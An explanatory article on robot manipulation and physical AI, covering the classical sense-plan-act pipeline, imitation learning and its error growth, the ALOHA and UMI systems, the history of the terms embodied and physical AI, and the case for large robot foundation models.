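# Physical AI and robotics: what changed, and whether a general-purpose robot brain is achievable

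## How robots were programmed, and how they came to be trained

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through machines, mainly robots. For most of the history of robotics, engineers hand-wrote the rules that controlled a robot's movements, using explicit models of geometry and physics. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly replaced these rules with neural networks trained on recorded examples or by trial and error. Several companies and laboratories now want to train a single large network that could control many kinds of robots on many tasks. People in the field call such a network a robot foundation model or, more loosely, a general-purpose robot brain.

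Robots have to move around (locomotion) and handle objects (manipulation). Manipulation has progressed much more slowly than locomotion. Picking up a mug, which any child can do, shows why.

### Picking up a mug the classical way

Classical robotics divides the job into perception, planning and control. *cuRobo* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, lists the standard pipeline in order: cameras, candidate grasps, inverse kinematics, a collision check, a path search and a controller.

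The software first needs the mug's pose, six numbers that give its position and orientation. A depth camera supplies a cloud of points in space, and a program shifts and turns a stored 3D model of the mug until the model's surface lies on the points. This makes three large assumptions: that somebody has stored a model of this mug, that the camera has a clear view, and that the engineers have measured exactly where the camera sits relative to the arm. In *Robotic Manipulation*, the notes for his MIT course, Tedrake (2024) postpones perception for a chapter so that students can first get an arm moving, and *Basic Pick and Place* (2023), a written summary of the lecture, lists perfect knowledge of the object's pose as an assumption. The engineers have also stored a grasp as a pose of the gripper relative to the mug, say with one finger inside the rim and one outside. Combining the two poses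 gives the place in the room that the gripper must reach.

An arm has motors at its joints, so the software must turn that gripper pose into joint angles. The opposite calculation is easy. For a flat arm with two links of lengths L₁ and L₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the hand sits at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Going from angles to position like this is forward kinematics. Inverse kinematics solves the same equations for the angles. *CS289*, a course at ShanghaiTech University (Schwertfeger, 2025), describes this as the more difficult direction. There is rarely a single answer. The two-link arm can reach most points with its elbow up or down, and an arm with six or more joints can hold one gripper pose in many ways. Some poses are out of reach and have no answer. Near certain arm positions, called singularities, a small movement of the hand requires a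 very large movement of the joints, and solvers often fail. The calculation also assumes that the links are rigid and their lengths are known exactly.

The planner next has to find a path. A set of joint angles is a point in a space with one dimension per joint, and the path must connect the current point to the goal without crossing any point where the arm would hit something. A common method, the rapidly exploring random tree, grows short movements from the start towards randomly chosen points, discards every branch that collides, and stops when a branch reaches the goal. Another program then smooths the jagged path into a curve. This works if the map of obstacles is complete and nothing on it moves in the meantime. In the version on the University of Washington slides, the search aims for only one chosen grasp, which leaves many chances to fail where obstacles are dense.

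Finally a feedback controller makes the motors follow the curve. Many times a second it measures the error e between where a joint should be and where it is, and sets the motor's effort to

u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt

a weighted sum of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Engineers call this a PID controller, and it is extremely good at moving an arm through empty air. Contact is another matter. Once the fingers touch the mug, what happens depends on friction, on the softness of the fingertips and on how hard they squeeze, and none of that is in the geometry. A current tutorial for simulated robots, Genesis' *Inverse kinematics and motion planning*, uses position control for one stage of lifting a cube and force control for another. In the preface to MIT's *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake writes that he knows of no state-of-the-art system that uses rigorous control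 theory to design the feedback for making and breaking contact.

A car factory is built so that nearly all of these assumptions hold. Fixtures hold each part in the same place, so somebody has to enter its pose only once. The manufacturer has drawings of every part. A fence keeps people out of the arm's path, and engineers can spend weeks tuning a movement that the robot will repeat for years. MIT's *Robotic Manipulation* notes in its introduction that factory robots have moved parts between bins for decades "with carefully curated parts".

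These assumptions fail in a kitchen. Nobody has a model of the particular mug the robot must pick up. Mugs differ in shape as well as position, so a pose fitted to a template of an average mug can put the handle centimetres from where it really is. The mug may be glass, which depth cameras read badly, or it may stand behind a bowl that is missing from the map. Because the steps run in sequence, a mistake in one carries through the later ones. If the pose is wrong by three centimetres, the gripper will miss the mug even if the planner and controller work perfectly.

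Deep learning has made the perception step much easier. Newer pick-and-place systems use it to handle very varied objects, often with suction cups, as long as it doesn't matter much exactly how the object lands. The rest of the pipeline is still in use, and *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes control theory among the field's foundations.

### Sense-plan-act, Brooks and Moravec

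People wanted robots to work out their own movements long before they could build the pipeline above. *MH-1, a computer-operated mechanical hand* (Ernst, 1961), an MIT doctoral thesis, described an arm and hand controlled by the TX-0, an early computer. Until then, a human had usually linked the computer to the physical world. Ernst explained at a conference the next year that MH-1's computer, once given a goal, had to sense its surroundings and choose its actions. MH-1 picked up blocks and stacked them. Industrial arms followed and have worked in factories for sixty years, but their hands have changed little. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the dominant robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two fingers that move together and apart.

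Until about 1985, most research robots ran a loop called sense-plan-act. The robot reads its sensors, builds a model of its surroundings, uses the model to compute a plan, carries out the next move and starts again. The standard example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute began work on in 1966. Its software could break a general command into steps without a programmer spelling out each one. The loop's weak point is the model. The plan and the robot's moves depend on it, but it takes time to build, and the room can change before the plan is ready.

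Brooks (1991), then at MIT, thought the model itself was the mistake. *Intelligence Without Representation* proposed building a robot from parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the sensors and motors, with no shared central representation. One such layer might keep a robot from bumping into things while another makes it wander, and a higher layer can override a lower one. Brooks built a series of mobile robots this way that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective on the paper, notes that Brooks also did away with engineered environments, the blocks and tidy rooms that earlier robots depended on.

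However, the evidence for Brooks's design came from mobile robots, and moving around an office requires much less precise knowledge of objects than grasping one by its handle. Neither side of the argument produced a dexterous hand. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the approaches to dexterity had been very mathematical and geometrical, and had not produced anything like human dexterity.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist of the period, wrote the best-known description of the wider pattern in 1988. He said it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox, which is a conjecture, is that evolution had many millions of years to improve seeing and moving and very little time to improve algebra. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of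 AI, made a related remark that matters more directly to engineers: "we're least aware of what our minds do best." A person who cannot say how she picks up a mug cannot write the program for it either, but she can pick up the mug while a machine records her.

### Training a policy

Instead of writing the program, engineers can train a policy, a function that takes what the robot senses and returns its next action. MIT (2025) lecture slides illustrate this design with a network that Levine, Finn and colleagues published in 2016. One part of the network turns camera images into a learned summary of the scene, and another turns that summary and the other sensor readings into actions. The network has no stored model of the mug and does not explicitly represent its pose.

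There are two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, based on the results. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations, recorded as pairs of observations and actions. Training adjusts the policy until its action for each observation is close to the demonstrator's. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs.

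*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the case for imitation. It is easy to show a robot how to grasp something, but it can be hard to write a reward that captures a good grasp. Imitation also needs no exploration, which saves data and tends to make training more stable. (On a physical arm, exploration means dropped objects, which is one reason so much reinforcement learning for robots happens in simulation.) Foster and colleagues trace the use of imitation in driving to 1988 and in helicopter flight to 2004.

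Contact is hard to model, which is a further argument for training robots to do fine manipulation. To open a small condiment cup, a robot has to tip the cup over, nudge it into the other gripper and prise off the lid. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* that modelling that contact and the way the lid bends would take significant research for this one task. A learned policy can be much simpler than such a model, because it only has to react to where the cup and lid are now, not predict how they will move.

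### Why small mistakes grow

When a robot learns by imitation, one mistake can make the next more likely by moving the robot into a situation the demonstrations don't cover. If a gripper drifts to a position it never reached in the demonstrations, its camera shows a view that is in none of them, and the next action is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on situations from the demonstrations, and the task takes T steps. The expected number of wrong actions can then exceed εT, which is what it would be if each mistake affected only one step.

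Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work through the extreme case in which the robot never gets back on track. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

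which for small ε is roughly εT²/2. Take an error rate of one in a thousand. Over 500 steps, or ten seconds at fifty commands a second, the sum comes to about 107 spoiled steps. Over 1,000 steps it comes to about 368, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the damage.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general form of the bound: the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and on some problems the excess does grow with the square of T. They propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The half-trained policy runs, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and those answers join the training data for the next round. If the expert could recover from any one mistake at a cost of at most u, the excess then grows roughly as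 uTε, in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger worked on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It is harder to use with a robot arm, where Zhao and colleagues found that such corrections take a lot of time and feel unnatural to a person who normally steers the arm directly.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the square law is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert. Foster and colleagues showed that error grows only linearly with task length if the learner uses one policy for every step, the expert is deterministic, and training uses the logarithmic loss (the standard one for language models). In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate once the scores were put on a common scale.

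That result relies on matching the expert's choices exactly, which is possible when the choices are words or chess moves. A motor command is a continuous quantity, so a policy will always be a little off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow much faster than quadratically. On some stable physical systems, even with a smooth and predictable expert, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy that chooses each action from the current state alone grows exponentially with the length of the task. This is again a worst case, and the error grows more slowly on many real tasks. Still, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that imitation will work as well for robots as it has for text.

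In practice, behavior cloning works partly because the policy outputs a run of future actions, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out before the next observation has any effect. Moving briefly without feedback interrupts the loop in which a policy reacts to its own small errors and enlarges them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, provided the machine is stable by itself, so that small disturbances die away. A low-level controller that holds each joint or the gripper to its target position supplies that stability. This controller is the oldest part of the classical pipeline, and it helps explain why a trained policy can replace the other parts. For machines without this stability, Zhang and colleagues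 recommend adding random noise to the demonstrator's movements, so that the recordings include recoveries. In fine work, however, a small jolt can ruin the demonstration.

### ALOHA: two arms for under $20,000

Action chunking caught on in robotics through a project that aimed largely to make equipment cheaper. Demonstrations for robots usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, and good two-handed equipment was very expensive. Zhao and colleagues put the most capable system they compared, a pair of dexterous hands from the Shadow Robot Company, at $400,000 or more. Their own system, ALOHA, cost under $20,000. It has two small "leader" arms at about $3,300 each, two larger "follower" arms at about $5,600 each, four ordinary webcams and some 3D-printed parts. The operator moves the leaders by hand, and the followers copy every joint angle fifty times a second,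 which avoids the need to solve inverse kinematics. With simple two-finger grippers, operators could reproduce 14 of 15 tasks that the Shadow system had performed in its demonstration videos.

The team then trained a separate policy for each of six tasks, using 50 demonstrations per task (100 for the hardest). The demonstrations for each task contained 10 to 20 minutes of recorded movement and took up to an hour to collect, including resets and mistakes. Training took about five hours on one consumer graphics card. The policy outputs target joint positions, and PID controllers inside the motors track them. Success ranged from 96% for pushing a battery into a remote control to 20% for threading a Velcro cable tie through its own loop, where the black tie was hard to see against the background. The best earlier method completed none of the six tasks.

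Chunking accounted for much of the gain. In simulation, average success rose from 1% when the policy chose one action at a time to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, then fell slightly for longer chunks, presumably because the robot could no longer react. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so a score of 88% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 70% and 96%. The objects also always started somewhere along a 15-centimetre line on the same table, in front of the same cameras. ALOHA showed that cheap, imprecise arms could do delicate work, but it provided little evidence about whether they could do it in other rooms.

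### UMI: demonstrations without a robot

A teleoperated robot has to be wherever the demonstration is, and few people will wheel four robot arms into a café. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, left the robot at home. Their device, UMI, is a gripper that a person holds and works with a trigger. The 3D-printed gripper costs $73 in parts and the GoPro camera on it, with accessories, another $298. (The robot that later runs the policy is extra, and it has to carry matching fingers and a matching camera.)

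Most of the design effort went into making the recording usable by a robot. A fisheye lens captures the surroundings, and two small mirrors at the edges of the picture add depth information by showing the scene from other angles. Software combines the video with data from the camera's motion sensors to work out the gripper's path, to within about 6 millimetres on average. The policy generates its action chunks using a technique called diffusion. It outputs movements relative to the gripper's current pose, so it doesn't matter where the robot's base stands. At run time, the system sends commands early to compensate for camera and motor delays that the handheld gripper didn't have. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

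| System | Task | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Insert a battery into a remote control | 50 | 96% |
| ALOHA | Put a shoe on a mannequin's foot and fasten it | 50 | 92% |
| ALOHA | Open a resealable bag | 50 | 88% |
| ALOHA | Open a condiment cup | 50 | 84% |
| ALOHA | Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 50 | 64% |
| ALOHA | Thread a Velcro cable tie | 100 | 20% |
| UMI | Turn an espresso cup and set it on its saucer | 305 | 100% |
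| UMI | Toss objects into the correct bins | 280 | 87.5% |
| UMI | Fold a sweater with two arms | 250 | 70% |
| UMI | Wash a dish, in seven steps | 258 | 70% |

All of these tests took place where the team had collected the data. The more important experiment tested the cup task in new places. Three people spent 12 person-hours recording 1,400 demonstrations with 15 different cups in 30 places, including homes, offices and restaurants. Chi and colleagues then tested the resulting policy in two places that were not in the data, an outdoor café table and the wet black top of a fountain. It succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts (71.7%), and did as well with new cups as with those used in training. A policy with the same pretrained vision network but trained only on the laboratory demonstrations failed every time, and the arm didn't even move towards the cup.

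Chi and colleagues take this as proof that varied data is essential, and that must be roughly right. But the laboratory set was smaller as well as less varied, with 305 demonstrations against 1,400, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from variety.

A demonstrator using UMI also recorded cup demonstrations more than three times as fast as with a six-way joystick, a common teleoperation device, though only about half as fast as with a bare hand. With the joystick, the same person failed to produce a single successful toss in 15 minutes. But UMI is heavy, has only two stiff-jointed fingers, and loses tracking in front of blank white walls. People can also move it in ways that a given robot arm cannot follow, so somebody has to filter out those recordings.

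The blog essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that these two papers did more for robot learning than any new algorithm of the time, because they let almost anyone collect a fairly large dataset. Google's SayCan and RT-2, which attached language models to robots, had drawn more attention. The essay contrasts ALOHA with the single research arm that used to cost $30,000, about the price of a complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms today. This is one practitioner's judgement, and it understates the importance of chunking, without which ALOHA's cheap demonstrations would have produced very little. But the number of later projects that build on the two papers supports it. *RUMI* (2026), a version of UMI with augmented reality and haptic feedback, cites other variants that record force, touch, 3D structure and whole-hand movements, and *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026)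 describes running ALOHA's training method on an entry-level computer.

However, each of the original policies did only one job. The network that set the cup on its saucer could not fold the sweater, and each new task required new demonstrations and another round of training.

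## How the names embodied AI and physical AI arose and spread

Researchers have mostly called projects like ALOHA and UMI "robot learning". Many companies now call the same work physical AI, and the Chinese government calls it embodied intelligence. Both names are older than the current boom and came from people who thought a robot's body mattered as much as its software, a view that fits poorly with the idea of one brain for every robot.

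### Embodied AI, from Turing to simulated houses

In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In it he imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine "should be allowed to roam the countryside" so that it could find things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to build a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body and have it work on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics.

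Histories of the field usually start two years later. *Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, traces the theory to 1950 and credits Turing with the idea that intelligence is inherently linked to physical experience. This overstates his commitment to the idea. In his 1950 paper, he recommended trying both an abstract activity such as chess and teaching a machine with good sense organs to speak English as starting points.

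Brooks made the word "embodiment" a slogan in 1991, when he stated it as one of the principles behind his office robots. He meant that a robot should have a body and deal with the world directly. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier went further in 1999. According to *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), they argued that intelligence arises from the structure and function of the body, so that its shape, mass distribution and surface friction all affect behaviour directly. The standard illustration is a pair of mechanical legs that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer because the lengths and weights of the parts produce the gait.

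The next researchers to use the name came largely from computer vision, and many had no robots. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) attributes the revival of the idea to new interest from computer vision, machine learning and robotics, at a time when neural networks could turn raw sensor signals into motor commands. Much of this work used simulated bodies. Habitat, a platform that Facebook's AI laboratory and several universities released in 2019, put a virtual agent inside 3D scans of real buildings and gave it tasks such as finding its way to a given point. The simulator could produce thousands of images a second, so an agent could practise far more than a real robot could, and a student could work on embodied AI with one graphics card.

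But the standard Habitat agent was a cylinder with a camera, and it moved forward a fixed distance or turned by a fixed angle. It lacked almost everything Pfeifer meant by a body. "Embodied" now meant roughly that the program saw the world from one place and that its actions changed what it saw next.

### Physical AI before NVIDIA

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, popularised the term "physical AI" but did not coin it. Miriyev and Kovac's *Skills for physical artificial intelligence* (2020), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used the term in its title more than three years before NVIDIA's campaign. Many people still credit Huang with the term, and Northeastern Global News' *Physical AI is already here. But what is it?*, from May 2026, describes it as "largely attributed" to him.

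Aslan Miriyev of Empa, the Swiss federal materials laboratory, and Mirko Kovač of Empa and Imperial College London defined physical AI as the theory and practice of creating physical systems that can do "tasks typically associated with intelligent organisms", according to Empa's *Physical AI (PAI)*. *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*, Brogan's article from Imperial's news office, credits their comment with defining the term for the first time, though somebody may well have used the two words together earlier. Miriyev and Kovač wanted universities to combine materials science, mechanical engineering, computer science, biology and chemistry in their teaching, so that students would learn to develop a robot's body and brain as a unit. Kovač complained to Brogan that robot bodies had lagged far behind robot brains, and he looked forward to robots "evolved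 and grown in the lab" from unconventional materials.

The term's meaning began to broaden within months. In *Physical Artificial Intelligence*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2021) extended it to self-driving cars, farm sensors, parcel sorting and monitors that detect when an elderly person falls. They divided physical AI into integrated systems, with all their parts in one machine, and distributed systems, with sensors and computers spread across a factory or city.

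In the same year Metin Sitti, who works on very small and soft robots, used a similar phrase, "physical intelligence", in a narrower sense. *Physical AI*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph of October 2026, summarises his usage as sensing, movement, memory and computation that the body itself carries out. The motorless walking legs would be a good example. Physical Intelligence is also the name of an American company, founded in 2024, that develops software meant to run on many different bodies, which is almost the opposite of Sitti's idea.

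No evidence suggests that NVIDIA took the term from any of these people. The phrase is an obvious one, and the company meant something else by it.

### NVIDIA and the "ChatGPT moment"

NVIDIA started with the older name. On 16 May 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), Huang told a semiconductor conference in Antwerp that the next wave of AI would be "embodied AI". NVIDIA (2023) reported that his examples were robots, autonomous vehicles and even chatbots that are smarter because they understand the physical world.

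A year later, Huang had changed the adjective. On 2 June 2024, before the Computex trade show in Taipei, he declared that "the next wave of AI is physical AI", according to NVIDIA. *The Era of Robotics Has Arrived, Says Nvidia CEO Jasen Huang* (Sun, 2024) quotes him on "Generative Physical AI" from the same speech, so the name had not quite settled.

Over the next two years NVIDIA repeatedly announced a "ChatGPT moment", meaning a breakthrough like the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. News reports disagree about whether the company said the moment was here or nearly here, and NVIDIA itself published both versions on the same day.

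| Date | Occasion | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2024 | Computex keynote | "Physical AI is here" | Spoken by Huang |
| 6 January 2025 | CES keynote | "The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner" | Spoken by Huang |
| January 2025 | Press release on the Cosmos models | "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is coming" | Written quotation from Huang |
| 5 January 2026 | Press release on robots | "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here" | Written quotation from Huang |
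| 5 January 2026 | Press release on self-driving cars | "The ChatGPT moment for physical AI is here" | Written quotation from Huang |
| 5 January 2026 | CES keynote | "The ChatGPT moment for physical AI is nearly here" | Narration in a film |

The first line comes from Quartz. The two lines from January 2025 come from NVIDIA (2025) and NVIDIA's release on Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for training robots. For 2026, the sentence about robotics comes from NVIDIA (2026), and the one about physical AI comes from NVIDIA's release on its driving models. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) correctly quoted the sentence about physical AI as a statement.

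Most of the confusion is about the last line. Fortune contrasted the confident press release with a "more measured" keynote, and attributed "nearly here" to Huang. In Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), the speaker is an unnamed "Speaker 3", who also narrates the films about NVIDIA's new computer and its partnership with Siemens. Huang starts speaking again when the film ends. Fortune was therefore comparing two pieces of NVIDIA's publicity, rather than Huang's writing and his speech.

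In his own remarks that day, Huang called self-driving cars "fully here" as the first large-scale market for physical AI and introduced robots as "the next journey". A year earlier, according to a transcript on Dailymotion, he said he expected very rapid breakthroughs in general robotics "in the next several years".

None of these statements came with a test that could prove it wrong. The legal notice in the 2026 robotics release even lists "the ChatGPT moment for robotics being here" among its forward-looking statements, which actual results may contradict. The comparison with ChatGPT does suggest a rough test. According to Fortune, the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years when the public got a product it could use in 2022. The equivalent for robots would be a machine that ordinary buyers could give new jobs to without an engineer. By that standard, it was premature to say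 in January 2026 that the moment was "here".

### What counts as physical AI

When NVIDIA took up the term in 2024, it defined physical AI as "models that can understand instructions and autonomously perform complex tasks" in the real world. Under this definition, the AI is the software, and the body is what it controls. NVIDIA's *What is Generative Physical AI?* starts from language models such as GPT and Llama and describes physical AI as an extension of them. A 2026 version, *What Is Physical AI?*, drops "generative" and gives factory robots and robotaxis as examples.

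ALOHA, a pair of cheap standard arms running a trained policy, is clearly physical AI in NVIDIA's sense. But it lacks half of what Miriyev and Kovač's 2020 definition called for, because nobody designed the arms and the policy together.

Other organisations have adapted the term for their own purposes. IBM uses "physical AI" for AI models applied to systems in physical space and "robotics" for the mechanics and control of the machines. *What Is Physical AI?* (Waite and Golota, 2026), written for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the American intelligence agencies, requires physical AI to be intelligence that can work "across many jobs". Under that definition, a policy that can only put a cup on a saucer would not qualify, and very little physical AI exists yet.

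The Shanghai monograph has the most careful definition and the widest. A system counts if it perceives physical conditions, keeps some representation of how its actions affect them, intervenes through a physical interface, and uses feedback to pursue its objectives. It doesn't need to be a robot, and one example is a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. Degrave and colleagues trained this controller by reinforcement learning in 2022, and it adjusts the magnets to hold the plasma in a chosen shape. City traffic lights would count too if their software measures the traffic, changes the signals and responds to the result. Li and colleagues had proposed much the same extension in 2021 with their distributed physical AI.

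The monograph uses the same definition to separate physical AI from embodied AI. A Habitat agent is embodied but not physical, because nothing it does changes the real world. The tokamak controller is physical but has no body in the usual sense. A household robot is both. The lower boundary is vague, as the monograph notes, because a simple fixed regulator works on some of the same principles as an adaptive system and differs from it by degree. The monograph presents its definition as a way of organising the subject, not as one the literature has agreed on.

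The wide definitions of physical AI could mislead readers about whether a general-purpose robot brain is achievable. In the Shanghai sense, a working robotaxi or tokamak controller counts as a success for physical AI. But a robotaxi avoids touching things and a tokamak controller runs one machine, so success with either is weak evidence that one network could learn to fold sweaters and wash dishes on several kinds of robot.

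### Embodied intelligence in Chinese policy

China's official term is *jùshēn zhìnéng*, literally "embodied intelligence", which government translators usually render as "embodied AI". Premier Li Qiang first included it in the annual Government Work Report in March 2025, listing it with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G as industries of the future and promising a mechanism to increase their funding. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee used the same term in its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, among industries that should become new sources of growth, but neither passage defines it.

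Such lists matter in China because local governments and state funds use them as a guide to what to support. By November 2025 the national planning agency had counted more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries, and was warning of a glut of very similar products. The name alone did not cause this, since Beijing had already published guidance on humanoid robots in 2023.

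The geographical split is not strict. The Shanghai AI Laboratory called its 2026 monograph *Physical AI* and credited it to the "Physical Intelligence Team".

### What the new name changed

The techniques came before the name. ALOHA, UMI and Google's RT-2 came out before Huang's speech at Computex. After the speech, the main changes were in who used the term and how broad a subject it covered.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found the field so new that it "lacks a shared name". Companies were using "embodied AI", "physical AI", "embodied machine intelligence" and "generative physical AI". Of these four, "physical AI" had risen the most in American Google searches over the previous year. The measure is crude, because some of those searches were presumably for NVIDIA's announcements or shares. Amazon, which reports operating a million robots, has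 also adopted the phrase, and Northeastern University has a Physical AI Research Initiative.

NVIDIA has the clearest interest in the name. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang debuts new AI platform*, Goldman (2025) explains that the company cannot rely only on the current wave of AI and has to help create the next source of demand for its chips. At CES 2026 Huang said that physical AI requires three computers, one to train the model, one to simulate the world and one inside the robot, and NVIDIA sells all three. It gives away models such as GR00T, which control humanoid robots, and Huang told the audience that his "only request is use a little bit of NVIDIA wherever you can".

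So far, physical AI is a bet on the future for NVIDIA. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company reported $130.5 billion of revenue, of which $1.7 billion came from automotive, the reported category closest to physical AI. That figure somewhat understates the business because it excludes chips that customers use in data centres to train robots. By March 2026, NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of another keynote named physical AI in its opening summary, along with inference, reasoning and agents, as one of the workloads behind the company's growth.

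A broad name also allows very large forecasts. CSET cites Morgan Stanley analysts who expect the market for humanoid robots to grow from tens of millions of dollars to $5 trillion by 2050. NVIDIA's account of the 2024 speech mentions a "$50 trillion industrial digitization shift". That figure is conceivable only if physical AI includes factories, warehouses and everything that moves inside them.

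Actual investment is much smaller but has grown fast. Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in November 2024 and another $600 million a year later, at a valuation of $5.6 billion. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced more than $1 billion in funding in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, with NVIDIA among the investors. In China, the start-up TARS raised $120 million in its first round in March 2025. The new name probably explains little of this, since investors seem to have been paying for the prospect of a ChatGPT for robots, whatever it was called. *The New York Times* introduced Physical Intelligence in 2024 as a "Robot A.I. Specialist", and the trade press called TARS an "embodied AI" start-up.

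The evidence that people have moved is weaker. CSET cites reports that OpenAI reopened its robotics division in early 2025. NVIDIA counts two million robotics developers among its users and says that robotics is the fastest-growing category on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These figures come from a vendor, and although they show that more people are downloading robot software, they don't show that the label attracted them.

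Sources disagree about whether physical AI is a new field. Kimberly Powell, an NVIDIA vice president, called it "a new concept" in January 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *NVIDIA heralds ‘physical AI’ era with Cosmos platform launch*). *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) treats it as largely another name for embodied AI. CSET accepts that AI and robotics are converging in a new way, but finds that the main obstacles, in hardware and cost, have troubled roboticists for generations. Academic engineers sometimes apply the term to existing technology. In an article that called physical AI "still largely theoretical", Yanzhi Wang of Northeastern gave robotic arms on assembly lines and autonomous warehouse robots as examples already at work. Both descriptions can be true only because the term covers old automation as well as the general-purpose machines that people hope to build.

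"New label" is therefore more accurate than "new field", although the shift from written programs to trained models is real. Roboticists have argued more about that shift than about the name. In May 2025, they held a public debate at ICRA, their largest conference, on whether data would solve robotics.

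## The case for one large model trained on robot data

In the ICRA debate, two MIT professors, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, argued for relying on data. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus accepted that solutions from physics are "powerful and elegant" when engineers can model the task, but said that "the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse". She doubts that first-principles models can capture tasks such as folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line. Her laboratory therefore uses sensors to record the joint and muscle movement, gaze and fingertip pressure of volunteers cooking in a test kitchen. The recordings include rare events, such as an ingredient slipping, that a programmer might never think to plan for.

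Tedrake described a robot with two arms and simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from several tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Such recoveries would limit how much small mistakes grow in imitation learning. But Tedrake was describing an observation in a talk, not a controlled comparison, and the demonstrations may have included some of the recoveries. He also only partly holds the position that one large model trained on robot data is enough. He told the audience that robots also need to sense force and touch, that solving robotics may take decades, and that it will probably require both data and models.

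Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the purest form of this case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that depends on what researchers know about the problem. In chess, many researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this view, the stored grasps and collision maps used in robotics are like hand-written chess knowledge.

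The chess program needed only faster hardware to search more positions, but a robot policy also needs recordings. Recording an hour of teleoperation takes an hour of a person's time, however cheap chips become. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, reports that Google used 13 robots over 17 months to record the roughly 130,000 episodes behind its RT-2 model. The scaling position therefore also depends on the claim that data from one task helps with others.

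Physical Intelligence has built its business on that claim. In *π0*, the paper on the company's first model, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) draw an analogy with software that recognises birds, which is probably easier to build from a model trained on all kinds of pictures than from pictures of birds alone. A general robot model can likewise use data from other tasks, other robots and the web, and varied data includes more examples of correcting and recovering from mistakes. They trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering 68 tasks, then fine-tuned it on new ones. With one hour of demonstrations of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 did significantly better than the methods they compared it with. With five hours, π0 and the other methods performed about equally. There were only ten trials per condition, but the results suggest that general training reduces the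 number of demonstrations needed to learn a new task rather than improving the final performance.

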